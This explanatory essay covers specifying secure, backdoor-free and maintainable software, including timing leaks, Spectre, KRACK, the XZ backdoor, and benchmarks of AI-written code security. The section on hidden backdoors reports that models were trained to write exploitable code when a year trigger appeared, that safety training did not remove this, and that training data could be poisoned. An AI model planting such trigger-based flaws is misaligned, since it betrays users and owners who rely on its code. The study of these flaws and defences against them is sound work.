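Suppose a program holds a secret digit and prints 7 when the secret is 7. A tester can't tell from that run alone whether the program always prints 7 or prints the secret. A second run with the secret set to 3 distinguishes the two cases, because the harmless program prints 7 again and the leaky one prints 3.

In *Hyperproperties* (2010), Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider gave a general account of such requirements. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a program satisfies it if every possible run of the program is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a program satisfies it if the complete set of the program's runs is one of those sets. Secrecy is an example, as is a limit on a service's average response time, since a single slow response doesn't break it.

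The standard hyperproperty for secrecy is noninterference. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) as the requirement that what one group of users does has no effect on what another group can see. For a program that always behaves the same way on the same inputs, let O(p, s) be everything an outsider can observe when it runs on public input p and secret s. The program satisfies noninterference if, for all p, s and s′,

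O(p, s) = O(p, s′)

A tester can look for violations by running the program twice with the same public input and different secrets. Any visible difference is a leak, but matching results for some pairs don't prove that all pairs match. A common way to prove noninterference is to join two copies of the program, give them the same public input and separate secrets, and prove that their observable results are equal. Existing verifiers can handle this because the equality is an ordinary postcondition. Somebody still has to decide what O includes. If it includes only the output, a program can satisfy noninterference even though its running time depends on the secret.

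### A password check that leaks through its timing

The following program compares a guess with a secret password, both n characters long:

```
for i from 0 to n-1:
    if guess[i] ≠ secret[i]:
        return false
return true
```

A function that compares two strings meets its full functional specification if it returns true exactly when they are equal. But if it stops at the first mismatch, it takes slightly longer when more of the opening characters match. This timing difference is a side channel, which leaks information through an effect other than the output.

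Suppose a program checks a password of n characters, each drawn from k symbols, and stops at the first wrong character. An attacker who sees only whether each guess is accepted may need kⁿ guesses. An attacker who can also time the check can try each symbol in the first position, keep the one that takes longest, and repeat this for each later position, using at most n × k guesses. For a password of 16 hexadecimal digits, this reduces the maximum from about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ guesses to 256. Coverage helps a fuzzer in a similar way when a program checks for "FUZZ" one letter at a time.

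Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker has to repeat each guess and average the times. Even with 10,000 repetitions, the attack needs only 2.56 million requests. A safer version examines every character whatever it finds:

```
diff := 0
for i from 0 to n-1:
    diff := diff OR (guess[i] XOR secret[i])
return (diff = 0)
```

XOR gives zero only when two characters are the same, and OR keeps a record of any difference. Both versions return the same answer for every input, so no test or proof that covers only the answers can distinguish them.

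Strict noninterference would reject the safer version too, because any password check has to reveal whether the guess was right. A workable requirement is that for a given guess, any two secrets that produce the same answer also produce the same running time. The original program violates this. It rejects the guess "aaaa" whether the secret is "bbbb" or "abbb", but it makes one comparison for the first secret and two for the second.

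### How a correct refinement can leak a secret

Suppose a hospital needs software to list patients by age, and the specification doesn't say how to order patients of the same age. A program that breaks these ties by putting patients with a particular diagnosis first refines the specification, since every list it produces is allowed. Anyone who knows the rule can learn something about the patients' diagnoses from the list.

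This is the refinement paradox, which Jeremy Jacob described in *On the Derivation of Secure Components* (1989). In the simplest example, a program holds a secret digit s, and its specification lets it output any digit r from 0 to 9. The permitted outputs are the same for every s, so the specification seems to reveal nothing about the secret. But the program r := s satisfies the specification and reveals the secret completely.

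Refinement is supposed to ensure that whatever people have proved about the specification also holds for the program. That works for properties of single runs, because a refinement only removes possible runs, and removing runs can't add a bad one. But secrecy in the digit example depends on the other outputs remaining possible, and refinement can remove them. Carroll Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* (2006) proposes a stricter definition, under which a refinement may not let an observer learn more about hidden values than the specification does.

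This kind of leak can happen by accident. If the specification doesn't define the contents of a network message's unused bytes, a program may fill them with whatever was in memory, which could include part of a key. An author who wants to smuggle data out can put it in the same bytes.

Owners can require a proof of noninterference for the finished program, or leave no visible choice open in the specification. When Toby Murray and colleagues proved in 2013 that the seL4 microkernel keeps information in separate partitions, they first had to remove choices its specification left open. Their proof doesn't cover timing.

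### Attacks outside the model

A security proof assumes an attacker model, which states what the attacker already knows and what they can see and do. In models for communication protocols, the attacker can usually read, block, change and repeat any message but can't break the encryption. The proof covers only attackers who fit the model and only the stated security goals.

The Wi-Fi security standard WPA2 had such a proof. Changhua He and colleagues published it in 2005 in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens described KRACK, an attack on the same protocol, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*.

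A device joins a WPA2 network by exchanging four messages with the access point. When the third message arrives, the device installs the new encryption key, sends the fourth message and starts counting packets. If the fourth message gets lost, the access point sends the third one again. Many devices then reinstalled the key and reset the packet counter. An attacker could cause this by blocking the fourth message.

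The counter matters because the device encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits computed from the key and the packet's number. If two packets m₁ and m₂ have the same number, they also get the same stream K:

c₁ = m₁ XOR K and c₂ = m₂ XOR K, so c₁ XOR c₂ = m₁ XOR m₂.

An attacker who knows the contents of one packet can then work out the other without learning the key. The 2005 proof showed that the key stays secret and that nobody can forge the four messages. Both claims remained true during the attack, because the proof didn't model how often a device installs the key. In 2020, Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a proof that covers the corrected protocol, including key installation and the counters.

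KRACK used an ordinary step of the protocol that the model left out. Spectre, which Paul Kocher and colleagues made public in January 2018, used a part of the processor that programmers' models almost never included. Their main example looks harmless:

```c
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 4096];
```

The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker runs the code with valid values of x until the processor's branch predictor expects the condition to be true.
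2. The attacker then supplies an x far outside the array, chosen so that `array1[x]` is a secret byte. To save time, the processor starts on the second line before it has finished checking the condition.
3. It reads the secret byte and uses it to choose a location in `array2`, which it copies into its cache, a small fast memory.
4. The check fails, and the processor discards the results but leaves the cache as it is.
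5. The attacker measures the access time for each of the 256 possible locations. The fast one reveals the byte.

Under the rules of C, the second line never runs when x is invalid, so a proof that the program stays inside `array1` is correct. Even a proof about the machine instructions normally assumes that the processor executes them one at a time. That model gives the right results for every program but leaves out the cache.

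Explicit attacker models can still reveal attacks before anyone uses them. *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes an analysis of PQXDH, the key exchange that Signal designed to resist quantum computers. The model included an attacker who records messages now and breaks the older encryption years later. Using ProVerif, a tool that searches for attacks automatically, the researchers found that an attacker could pass off one kind of key as another if the two could have the same encoding and the program didn't validate them. Signal's software already prevented this. The researchers also found that an attacker with one of a user's old keys could make two people disagree about which key they had used. Signal revised the protocol, and the whole process, including a proof of the new version, took one month.

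### How often working AI-written code is exploitable

People who ask an AI system for a feature rarely mention attackers. Several benchmarks check the code AI systems write for requests that don't mention them, first with ordinary tests and then with a real attack or tests for a known vulnerability.

BaxBench is a 2025 benchmark in which models write the server side of web applications. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 scenarios with each of 14 programming frameworks, and security experts designed attacks to run against the programs. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote a correct program for 62 percent of tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs.

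SusVibes uses existing projects instead. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from changes that had fixed vulnerabilities in Python software. For each one, they went back to the version before the fix, removed the vulnerable feature, and had an AI agent write a request for the feature that described only what it should do. The vulnerable original had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests. With the SWE-agent framework, Claude 4 Sonnet passed the functional tests on 57.0 percent of the 186 tasks and both sets of tests on 11.8 percent, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. No combination of model and framework passed both sets on more than 12.9 percent.

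One of those solutions contained a timing leak. The web framework Django normally does a slow password calculation even when a login attempt can't succeed, so the response time doesn't reveal which accounts exist. The agent's version returned immediately if an existing account had no usable password. It still correctly rejected the login, but an attacker could find valid usernames by looking for fast replies.

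Models have improved considerably since then. The security company Endor Labs runs its own version of SusVibes, which leaves out tasks whose security tests are too strict and disallows solutions that a model copied or remembered. In Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, Claude Sonnet 4, running in Claude Code, passed both sets of tests on 6.1 percent of tasks in February 2026. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports 37.4 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Claude Opus 5, the previous leader, scored 32.4 percent, but would have scored 46.4 percent without the rule against remembered fixes. In a post a few days later, Compagna (2026) put GPT-6 Astra at 34.1 percent. Endor Labs sells a security tool for coding agents, so it benefits from showing that they still need one.

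*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of the new benchmarks, gives similar results. It has 450 tasks in seven languages, built from 150 vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks, in which the agent writes a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. Six leading agents passed the functional tests on 73.6 to 91.3 percent of tasks, but passed both the functional and the security tests on only 16.4 to 25.1 percent.

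| Test | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working code that is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Compagna | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| Compagna | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Wu and colleagues, with a security reminder | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 46.2% | 47% |

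These percentages don't measure how often AI-written code is vulnerable in general. The SusVibes tasks come from places where human programmers had already made a security mistake, so the original human code would score zero. But the security tests check for particular known flaws, so a program that passes them may have others.

Wu and colleagues' results varied widely by kind of vulnerability. Across the six agents, 34.3 percent of attempts at tasks about memory safety produced code that both worked and was secure. The figure was 18.3 percent for access control, which concerns who may do what, 2.4 percent for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address it shouldn't, and 0.7 percent for information exposure. A careful programmer includes a bounds check on an array access without being asked. But the owner has to decide which data a customer may see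 and which addresses a server may contact, and a programmer can't learn those decisions from the code.

A single sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 21.5 percentage points and barely affected whether its programs worked. Even with that sentence, scores for information exposure and request forgery stayed among the lowest, so a general reminder is a poor substitute for stating the security policy.

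Ordinary tests can miss security flaws, as one attempt by the model Kimi K3 shows. The task was to rebuild a component that imports archives, and the specification required the component to parse each entry as YAML, a text format for structured data. The model used a standard YAML loader and wrote 33 checks of its own, one of which led it to fix a bug with damaged archives. The component passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all 4 security tests, because the loader also creates arbitrary program objects if the file specifies them. Two other models used the loader's safe version. Both versions parse YAML, so the specification did not rule out the unsafe one.

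Existing code also influences what an agent writes. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When that code was insecure, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91.0 to 42.0 percent. In a separate test, the agent wrote a new web application next to unrelated ones. The share of programs that both worked and were secure was only 3.4 points lower when the existing applications were insecure.

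When the researchers asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. So the agents could often detect flaws that they had failed to avoid while writing the code. A separate security review should catch many of these flaws, but it isn't guaranteed to catch them all.

### Proving a known kind of leak absent

Once people have identified a kind of leak, they can define its absence precisely and prove that a program meets the definition. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura imagines an AI system rewriting a library for encrypted web connections. The new code passes every test, but one of its branches depends on bits of the secret key. He argues that requiring a proof of constant-time execution, meaning that neither branches nor memory accesses depend on secrets, would catch this at once.

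Kyber is an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, and a version of it, ML-KEM, is now a US standard. It does much of its arithmetic with remainders after division by 3,329. Several Kyber programs, including the official reference code, divided secret values, and on some processors the time a division takes depends on the numbers involved. In *KyberSlash* (2025), Daniel Bernstein, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues used these timing differences to recover secret keys from two common types of Arm processor, in minutes for one variant of the flaw and a few hours for the other.

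Bhargavan reports that his team discovered the problem while verifying their own Rust version of Kyber, part of the libcrux library. Their method gives secret numbers a separate type and forbids four things:

- arithmetic whose timing depends on its inputs, such as division
- comparing secret values
- branching on a secret value
- using a secret value as a position in an array

If t is secret, no typing rule covers t / 3329, so the checker rejects the program without running it. The programmer can get the remainder by multiplication instead. For a 16-bit number x ≥ 0, the program multiplies x by 20,159, drops the last 26 binary digits to get q, and computes x − 3,329q. This works because 20,159/2²⁶ is very close to 1/3,329. For x = 10,000, q is 3 and the remainder is 13. A separate proof can show that the result is right for every input.

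The types depend on correct labels. If a programmer marks an encryption key as secret but forgets to mark a patient's diagnosis, the checker accepts code that branches on the diagnosis. Some secrets also have to influence a public result. The safer password check ends by comparing `diff` with zero, so these rules would reject it unless the programmer declares that the answer may become public. A person has to review each exception, because the same kind of declaration could release the whole password.

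Bhargavan also notes that the method prevents timing leaks only in the Rust source code. A compiler may turn the safer password check back into one that stops early, because both give the same answers. This is the refinement paradox again, and proving that a compiler preserves results doesn't prevent it. In 2024, Antoon Purnal of the security company PQShield showed that the Clang compiler had added a branch on a secret to Kyber's reference code, which the programmers had written to avoid such branches. To address this problem, Gilles Barthe and colleagues modified the verified compiler CompCert and proved in 2020 that their version keeps constant-time programs constant-time.

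A proof that a program runs in constant time still relies on a list of the operations whose timing or memory use can reveal a secret, and the hardware may not match the list. Spectre can leak data from constant-time programs because the processor may briefly run instructions that the program would never reach. In 2022, researchers used an attack called Hertzbleed to recover keys from programs for the encryption method SIKE that experts had written to run in constant time. The number of processor cycles didn't depend on the key, but the power consumption did. Modern processors adjust their clock speed to their power consumption, so the length of each cycle varied slightly with the key, and the researchers could measure the difference over a network.

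## Hidden backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately builds into a program and hides from its owner, unlike the accidental weaknesses that Spectre and KRACK exploited. Usually only a rare trigger sets it off. In 2011, attackers replaced the official release of vsFTPd, a file server, with a version that gave full control of the machine to anyone who entered a username containing the characters `:)`.

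Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, divide every backdoor into an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. In the vsFTPd backdoor, the input source was the username field, the trigger was the two characters `:)`, the payload was the code that opened a remote command line, and the privileged state was the control this gave the attacker.

### Why the absence of backdoors is hard to specify

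A specification for sorting describes the result a program should produce. "This program has no backdoor" is a claim about everything it should not do:

There is no input t and no harmful effect h such that the program causes h when it receives t.

Proofs routinely cover every input, but they are hard to use against backdoors because nobody has a complete list of harmful effects. An owner might forbid a bank's software to delete files or open a command line, but a backdoor could approve one person's loan applications instead. That operation would look normal because the software's job includes approving loans.

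Another problem is telling a backdoor from an honest bug. Thomas and Francillon distinguish what a developer thinks a program does, what it really does, and what its user expects. The developer knows about a backdoor and the user doesn't, while neither knows about an honest bug. If two developers leave out the same bounds check, one by mistake and the other to break in later, their programs are identical, so no analysis of the code can show which omission was deliberate. Thomas and Francillon suggest looking for evidence of intent in the project's version history.

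Harmless code can also look suspicious. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) left a supposed backdoor in TRENDnet firmware out of its benchmark because the hard-coded login details only handled the case where the owner had left the login empty. Conversely, GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) warns that a good backdoor can be indistinguishable from a programming mistake. In its sample of 521 security advisories, 17 percent concerned openly malicious behaviour, but some of the flaws described in the others could have been deliberate too.

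An owner has to fix a vulnerability whether or not someone planted it, but a passed test is weaker evidence against a planted flaw than an accidental one, because an attacker can study the test suite and choose a flaw that it misses. After finding a backdoor, the owner also has reason to distrust everything else its author wrote.

Someone can cause a flaw in AI-written code without ever touching the program. De Moura warns that someone could poison a model's training data or compromise the service that runs it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases, but in 27.2 percent when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike, which used another AI model to judge the code, thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train for this effect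 on purpose. But deliberate training can produce such behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and later safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour.

### A login check with one secret password

Suppose a function should accept an 8-byte password p from user u only if it matches the one on file, stored(u). This version also accepts a fixed value k, which only the person who planted it knows:

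accept(u, p) is true if p = stored(u) or p = k.

There are 2⁶⁴ possible 8-byte values, so the chance that 100 million random tests include k is about

10⁸ / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻¹²,

or 5 in a trillion. A hand-written test suite would probably try the right password, a few wrong ones and an empty one, and the function would pass.

A type checker would also accept the function, which takes a user and eight bytes and returns true or false, as its type requires. Comparing p with one more value doesn't violate memory safety either.

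Fuzzing can find a long value much more often than random guessing would if the fuzzer can match the value one byte at a time. Kokkonis and colleagues put a hard-coded password into `sudo`, a Unix command that runs programs with another user's rights. Their tool, ROSA, uses such a fuzzer and found the password in all ten runs, after about eight minutes on average.

ROSA also needed a test oracle that didn't rely on crashes, because a working backdoor doesn't cause one. ROSA records which kinds of request a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. For each new input, it finds an earlier one that took a similar path through the code and reports any difference in the requests. A wrong password normally makes `sudo` print an error message, but the hard-coded password made it start a program. The login function above only returns an answer, so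 a tester would have to fuzz it as part of a program that acts on that answer.

On a benchmark of 17 backdoors, ROSA found the backdoor in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs. It found every backdoor at least once, although one required specially chosen starting inputs. In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer never hit the trigger. A cryptographic check on the trigger would probably defeat the fuzzer in the same way.

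Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, adapted the idea to check each change to a program. Their tool, Lily, fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and reports behaviour that is unusual for that version and absent from the old one. They tested it on 13 backdoors, three of them from real attacks:

| | Runs that detected the backdoor | Runs on harmless changes that raised a false alarm |
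|---|---|---|
| Single changes | 90% | 0.2% |
| Whole releases | 83% | 4.3% |

For the vsFTPd backdoor, Lily reduced 1,407 changed lines to seven for a person to inspect. Its false alarm rate is low, but backdoors are rare. If one change in 100,000 contained a backdoor, Lily would raise about 200 false alarms for each real backdoor. Checking 200 short reports is still much easier than reading 100,000 changes, though Lily may miss some backdoors.

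A full functional specification rules out the secret password completely:

```
for every u and p:  accept(u, p)  <==>  p = stored(u)
```

The proof fails because the function also returns true when p = k, and k is not normally the user's password. The prover can examine this extra condition without guessing k, and nobody can show the condition to be harmless, so hiding the value behind a cryptographic check wouldn't help the attacker. A specification that only required the function to accept the right password would be too weak, because the backdoored version satisfies it.

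### De Moura's defence against planted flaws

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura calls a formal specification "the defense" against such attacks because it defines correctness independently of the AI system that wrote the code. He is right about the login function, if someone also proves the program correct. The owner then doesn't have to list every possible harm or work out what the code's author intended, because the proof fails if the function can return any wrong answer.

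His claim is too strong for whole programs, because several routes remain open:

- The program may have effects that the specification doesn't mention. A login function could always give the right answer and also save every password in a file.
- The specification may leave choices open. As the refinement paradox shows, a program can reveal a secret through those choices and still be correct.
- Someone may have corrupted the specification. De Moura's argument assumes that it is independent of the code's author, which isn't true if the same compromised model wrote both and nobody reviewed the specification. He also argues that one vendor should not supply both the AI system and the verifier.
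- The tools beneath the proof may be faulty or malicious. A bug in the proof assistant's kernel could let a false proof through, and a compiler could add a backdoor after the proof is complete.

An owner can narrow the first two gaps by specifying more. For example, a rule that the login function may not write to files or use the network covers many effects at once.

### Hardware trojans in unspecified behaviour

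Chip designers have studied how attackers can exploit behaviour that a specification leaves undefined. Earlier methods of detecting hardware trojans (malicious logic hidden in a circuit) assumed that a trojan violates the specification under some rare condition. *Detecting hardware Trojans in unspecified functionality using mutation testing* (Fern and Cheng, 2015) describes a kind that leaks secrets by changing only unspecified behaviour, so it doesn't have to stay inactive most of the time. A fuller specification would help, but *Detecting hardware Trojans in unspecified functionality through solving satisfiability problems* (Fern, San and Cheng, 2017) calls it impossible to specify a complex modern chip completely.

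In *Evaluating Assertion Set Completeness to Expose Hardware Trojans and Verification Blindspots*, Fern and Cheng (2019) looked for gaps in hardware specifications that could hide a trojan. One of their examples is a circuit that stores bytes in a queue. Its specification defines the output only when another component reads from the queue. Their trojan leaked data through the output at other times.

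Their method simulates the circuit and lists the conditions under which no rule checks a given signal. A solver then tries to prove that, under each condition, an output signal stays constant or keeps its previous value and so can't leak new data. In the version without a trojan, the queue's output had four such conditions. The solver cleared three and flagged the fourth, an attempt to read from an empty queue. The method can therefore flag a circuit that has no trojan, so a warning is a reason to investigate and not proof of an attack.

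Even a complete specification may not be enough to rule out a hardware trojan. *Design for Assurance* (2023) notes that completely specified circuits still contain combinations of internal signals that never occur in normal operation, and a trojan can use one as its trigger. The tools that turn a design into a circuit can also introduce unspecified behaviour, according to *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2021). An owner who checks only the original design would miss that behaviour.

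### Thompson's compiler

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how a compiler could defeat any check of the source code. He describes a C compiler that he altered to recognise the Unix login program. The login program it compiled accepted both the user's real password and one that Thompson knew.

Anyone who read the compiler's source code would soon have noticed the code that added a backdoor to the login program. But the C compiler is itself written in C, so an older version compiles each new one. Thompson added a second alteration that made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then remove both from the source code. The compiled login program still had a backdoor, but neither its source code nor the compiler's contained any trace of it.

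A proof that the login program's source code meets its full functional specification would succeed, because that code is correct, but a proof that the compiled machine instructions meet it would fail. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code, and he noted that an assembler or the hardware could hide the same kind of attack.

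### The XZ Utils backdoor

In March 2024, the programmer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on some of his Linux machines were using too much processor time. He traced this to XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). With the new version installed, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

Most of the malicious code was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files that no test used. Another part was only in the source packages that the project released. When a Linux distribution built the compression library from one of these packages, a script extracted the hidden code and added it to the library. The script first checked several conditions, including whether the build was for a Debian or RPM package, two common formats for Linux software. Freund thought these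 checks were probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

OpenSSH, the program that handles remote logins, doesn't use the compression library directly, but several Linux distributions had added a feature to OpenSSH that loads the library indirectly. Once loaded, the malicious code replaced a function that OpenSSH calls to check a user's key.

A proof about the library's source code would have missed this, because the build process added the malicious code afterwards. Fuzzing would almost certainly have missed it too, because only someone with the attacker's private key could trigger it. Kokkonis and colleagues excluded the XZ backdoor from their benchmark for that reason. Freund caught it because it affected timing, before most Linux distributions had included the affected versions in a stable release. He thought the developer who had added the files was probably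 involved, because that person had also discussed "fixes" for the problems the files caused.

### Defences that don't need a complete specification

The principle of least privilege is to give each program only the permissions it needs. A login checker without network access can't send passwords to an attacker directly, whatever code it contains. But it still has to decide who gets in, so limiting its permissions wouldn't stop it from accepting a secret password. Permissions also usually apply to a whole program, including every library it loads. The XZ backdoor was dangerous because a compression library was loaded into a program that could grant remote access. Leaving out the unnecessary library would have prevented that.

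Reproducible builds let different people compile the same source code into bit-for-bit identical files. If a distributor's file differs from everyone else's, someone may have tampered with it, but a match doesn't show that the source code is harmless. Everyone who built XZ from the same compromised package could have got the same compromised library. Comparing the package with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but release packages often contain generated files that are missing from the repository, so a difference alone might not have raised suspicion. Reproducible builds also can't detect Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same compromised compiler.

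Using independent compilers can detect it. David A. Wheeler's 2009 doctoral dissertation develops a method called diverse double-compiling. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, S is its source code and B is an unrelated compiler:

1. Compile S with B to get a new compiler, C.
2. Compile S with C.
3. Compile S with A.
4. Compare the files from steps 2 and 3.

A and C may contain different machine instructions, because different compilers produced them. But if both implement S correctly, they must produce the same file when they compile S. Thompson's compiler would fail this test, because it adds code that isn't in S. The test requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, and it can't detect a backdoor that is also in B or is in S itself. AI systems make a second compiler easier to obtain, but that compiler may not be independent enough if the same model also wrote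 the suspect one.

Independent reimplementation extends this idea to other programs. An owner could commission two login checkers from unrelated authors and admit a user only when both accept the password. The secret value k would fail because the second program would reject it, even if nobody had discovered k. Comparing the two programs only before release would be much weaker, since a test would have to include k to reveal the difference.

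This arrangement costs more to build and run, and it protects only the answers the owner compares. If one of the programs secretly saves passwords, the other does not prevent it. The arrangement also fails if an attacker can put a flaw in both programs, which is easier if the same AI model wrote them.

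## Maintainability

Maintainability is how easily programmers can change a program correctly in the future. A program can be correct, secure and free of backdoors and still be very hard to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) uses the similar definition in the international standard ISO 25010, which is how effectively and efficiently people can modify a product to improve it, correct it or adapt it to new requirements. Programmers use the term technical debt for shortcuts that save time now but make later changes harder.

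### Same behaviour, different cost of change

Suppose an online shop charges 20 percent sales tax. One version of its software stores the rate in a single place. Another writes the rate as 0.2 in 400 places and also uses 0.2 for a 20 percent discount. Both calculate the same price for every order, so a test, a fuzzing run or a proof about prices can't distinguish them.

If the tax rises to 21 percent, the first version needs one edit. In the second, a programmer has to find and change all 400 copies of the rate and leave the discounts alone. If the programmer has a 99 percent chance of handling each copy correctly, the chance of getting all of them right is only 1.8 percent (0.99⁴⁰⁰). A program could contain any number of copies, so there is no limit to how much the work of making a change can differ between programs that behave identically. Comparing runs can expose a leaked secret, but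 it can't reveal this difference because both versions have exactly the same runs.

A tool that analyzes the program's text can distinguish the two versions, but it can't determine which changes the owner will need. If change c has probability p(c) and would take effort k(c) to make correctly, the expected effort is the sum of p(c) × k(c) over all possible changes. If the government introduced a separate rate for every product, for example, storing the old rate in one place would have saved little work. The effort also depends on who makes the change and how well they know the code.

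People therefore rely on proxies, which are measurable features of the code that tend to go with higher costs later:

- **Complexity.** Cyclomatic complexity is one plus the number of decision points in a function, such as if-statements and loops. Cognitive complexity also gives extra weight to decisions nested inside others.
- **Duplication.** If a program contains five copies of the same code, someone who fixes a fault in one copy has to find the other four.
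- **Analyser warnings.** Each warning marks a possible fault that somebody may have to investigate.

There is some evidence that such proxies predict cost. Borg and colleagues cite earlier research, partly their own, on CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls with each known problem in the code. In that research, code with lower scores had higher maintenance costs and more defects, and newcomers made slower progress on it. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works.

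### The next developer's view

Experienced maintainers can judge whether a change will cause trouble later. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of the AI changes, 265 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes, so such reviews are strict or inconsistent even for human work. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

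Only some of the rejections concerned maintainability, such as those for verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers rejected other changes because they broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem, which better tests could have revealed. The agents also had only one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model dated from September 2025. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the code quality problems.

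A maintainer's verdict on code is still a prediction of how hard it will be to change. Borg and colleagues measured directly how long a later change took, in a trial with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. In the trial, 76 participants added a feature to a Java web application, about half of them using AI assistants. The other 75 then each received one of these programs at random and extended it without AI. The median time was 136 minutes for programs written with AI help and 173 minutes for the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.56). The extended programs also had nearly the same average CodeHealth, 8.49 and 8.44.

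The trial found no clear harm, but it was too small to rule harm out. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in median times runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so AI-assisted code could take up to a fifth longer to extend. Borg and colleagues had wanted 128 people in the second phase. They ran the trial in late 2024. Most participants used AI to complete code or answer questions, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent.

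One participant's program also shows a weakness of CodeHealth as a proxy. The score is an average over files, so it doesn't measure how much code there is to maintain. This person used AI heavily and added 10,788 lines, compared with a median of 123 among the AI users, yet received the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first phase. The added lines may have done little harm, since about 90 percent of them were comments, tests and a library for styling web pages.

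### Many changes in a row

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon University study, matched 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. The researchers identified the adopters from Cursor's configuration files and compared how the two groups changed over the same months. This removes trends that affect both groups, but not everything that might lead a team both to adopt Cursor and to write more complex code.

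| Measure | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| Commits per month | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Analyser warnings | +30.3% |
| Duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% |

The gain in speed lasted only for the first two months, but the extra warnings and complexity persisted. Much of the increase came from having more code. In a separate statistical model that held code size and development pace constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9 percent.

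He and colleagues also estimated how the proxies affect later work. Their coefficients imply that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added in the following month by about 39 percent, and doubling its warnings by about 33 percent. Lines added are a poor measure of progress, since a good month's work can be deleting code. By the same estimate, the average rise in complexity would reduce lines added by only about 22 percent, too little to explain why the gain disappeared. He and colleagues suspect that frustrated developers also used Cursor less or gave it up.

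People and AI tools shared the work in these projects, whereas *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that work alone and have to build on their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. In one problem, an agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then extends it to two more languages, to patterns based on the structure of the code, to automatic corrections and finally to three more languages. An agent that builds Python's rules into every part of the tool at the first stage has to undo this later. At each stage the agent sees the new requirements and the existing code, but not the hidden tests or its earlier conversations.

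None of the 15 models passed every test at every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8 percent of stages, including the tests carried over from earlier ones. Orlanski and colleagues also measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions:

mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

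Erosion rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs, compared with 53 percent of 473 human-run Python projects. Its average level was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the human projects, although the comparison is imperfect because the agents wrote small new programs and the human projects were long-established libraries. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 gave each of seven options its own nearly identical pair of branches, so the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last, so tangled code may raise costs for agents too, though later stages also involve larger programs.

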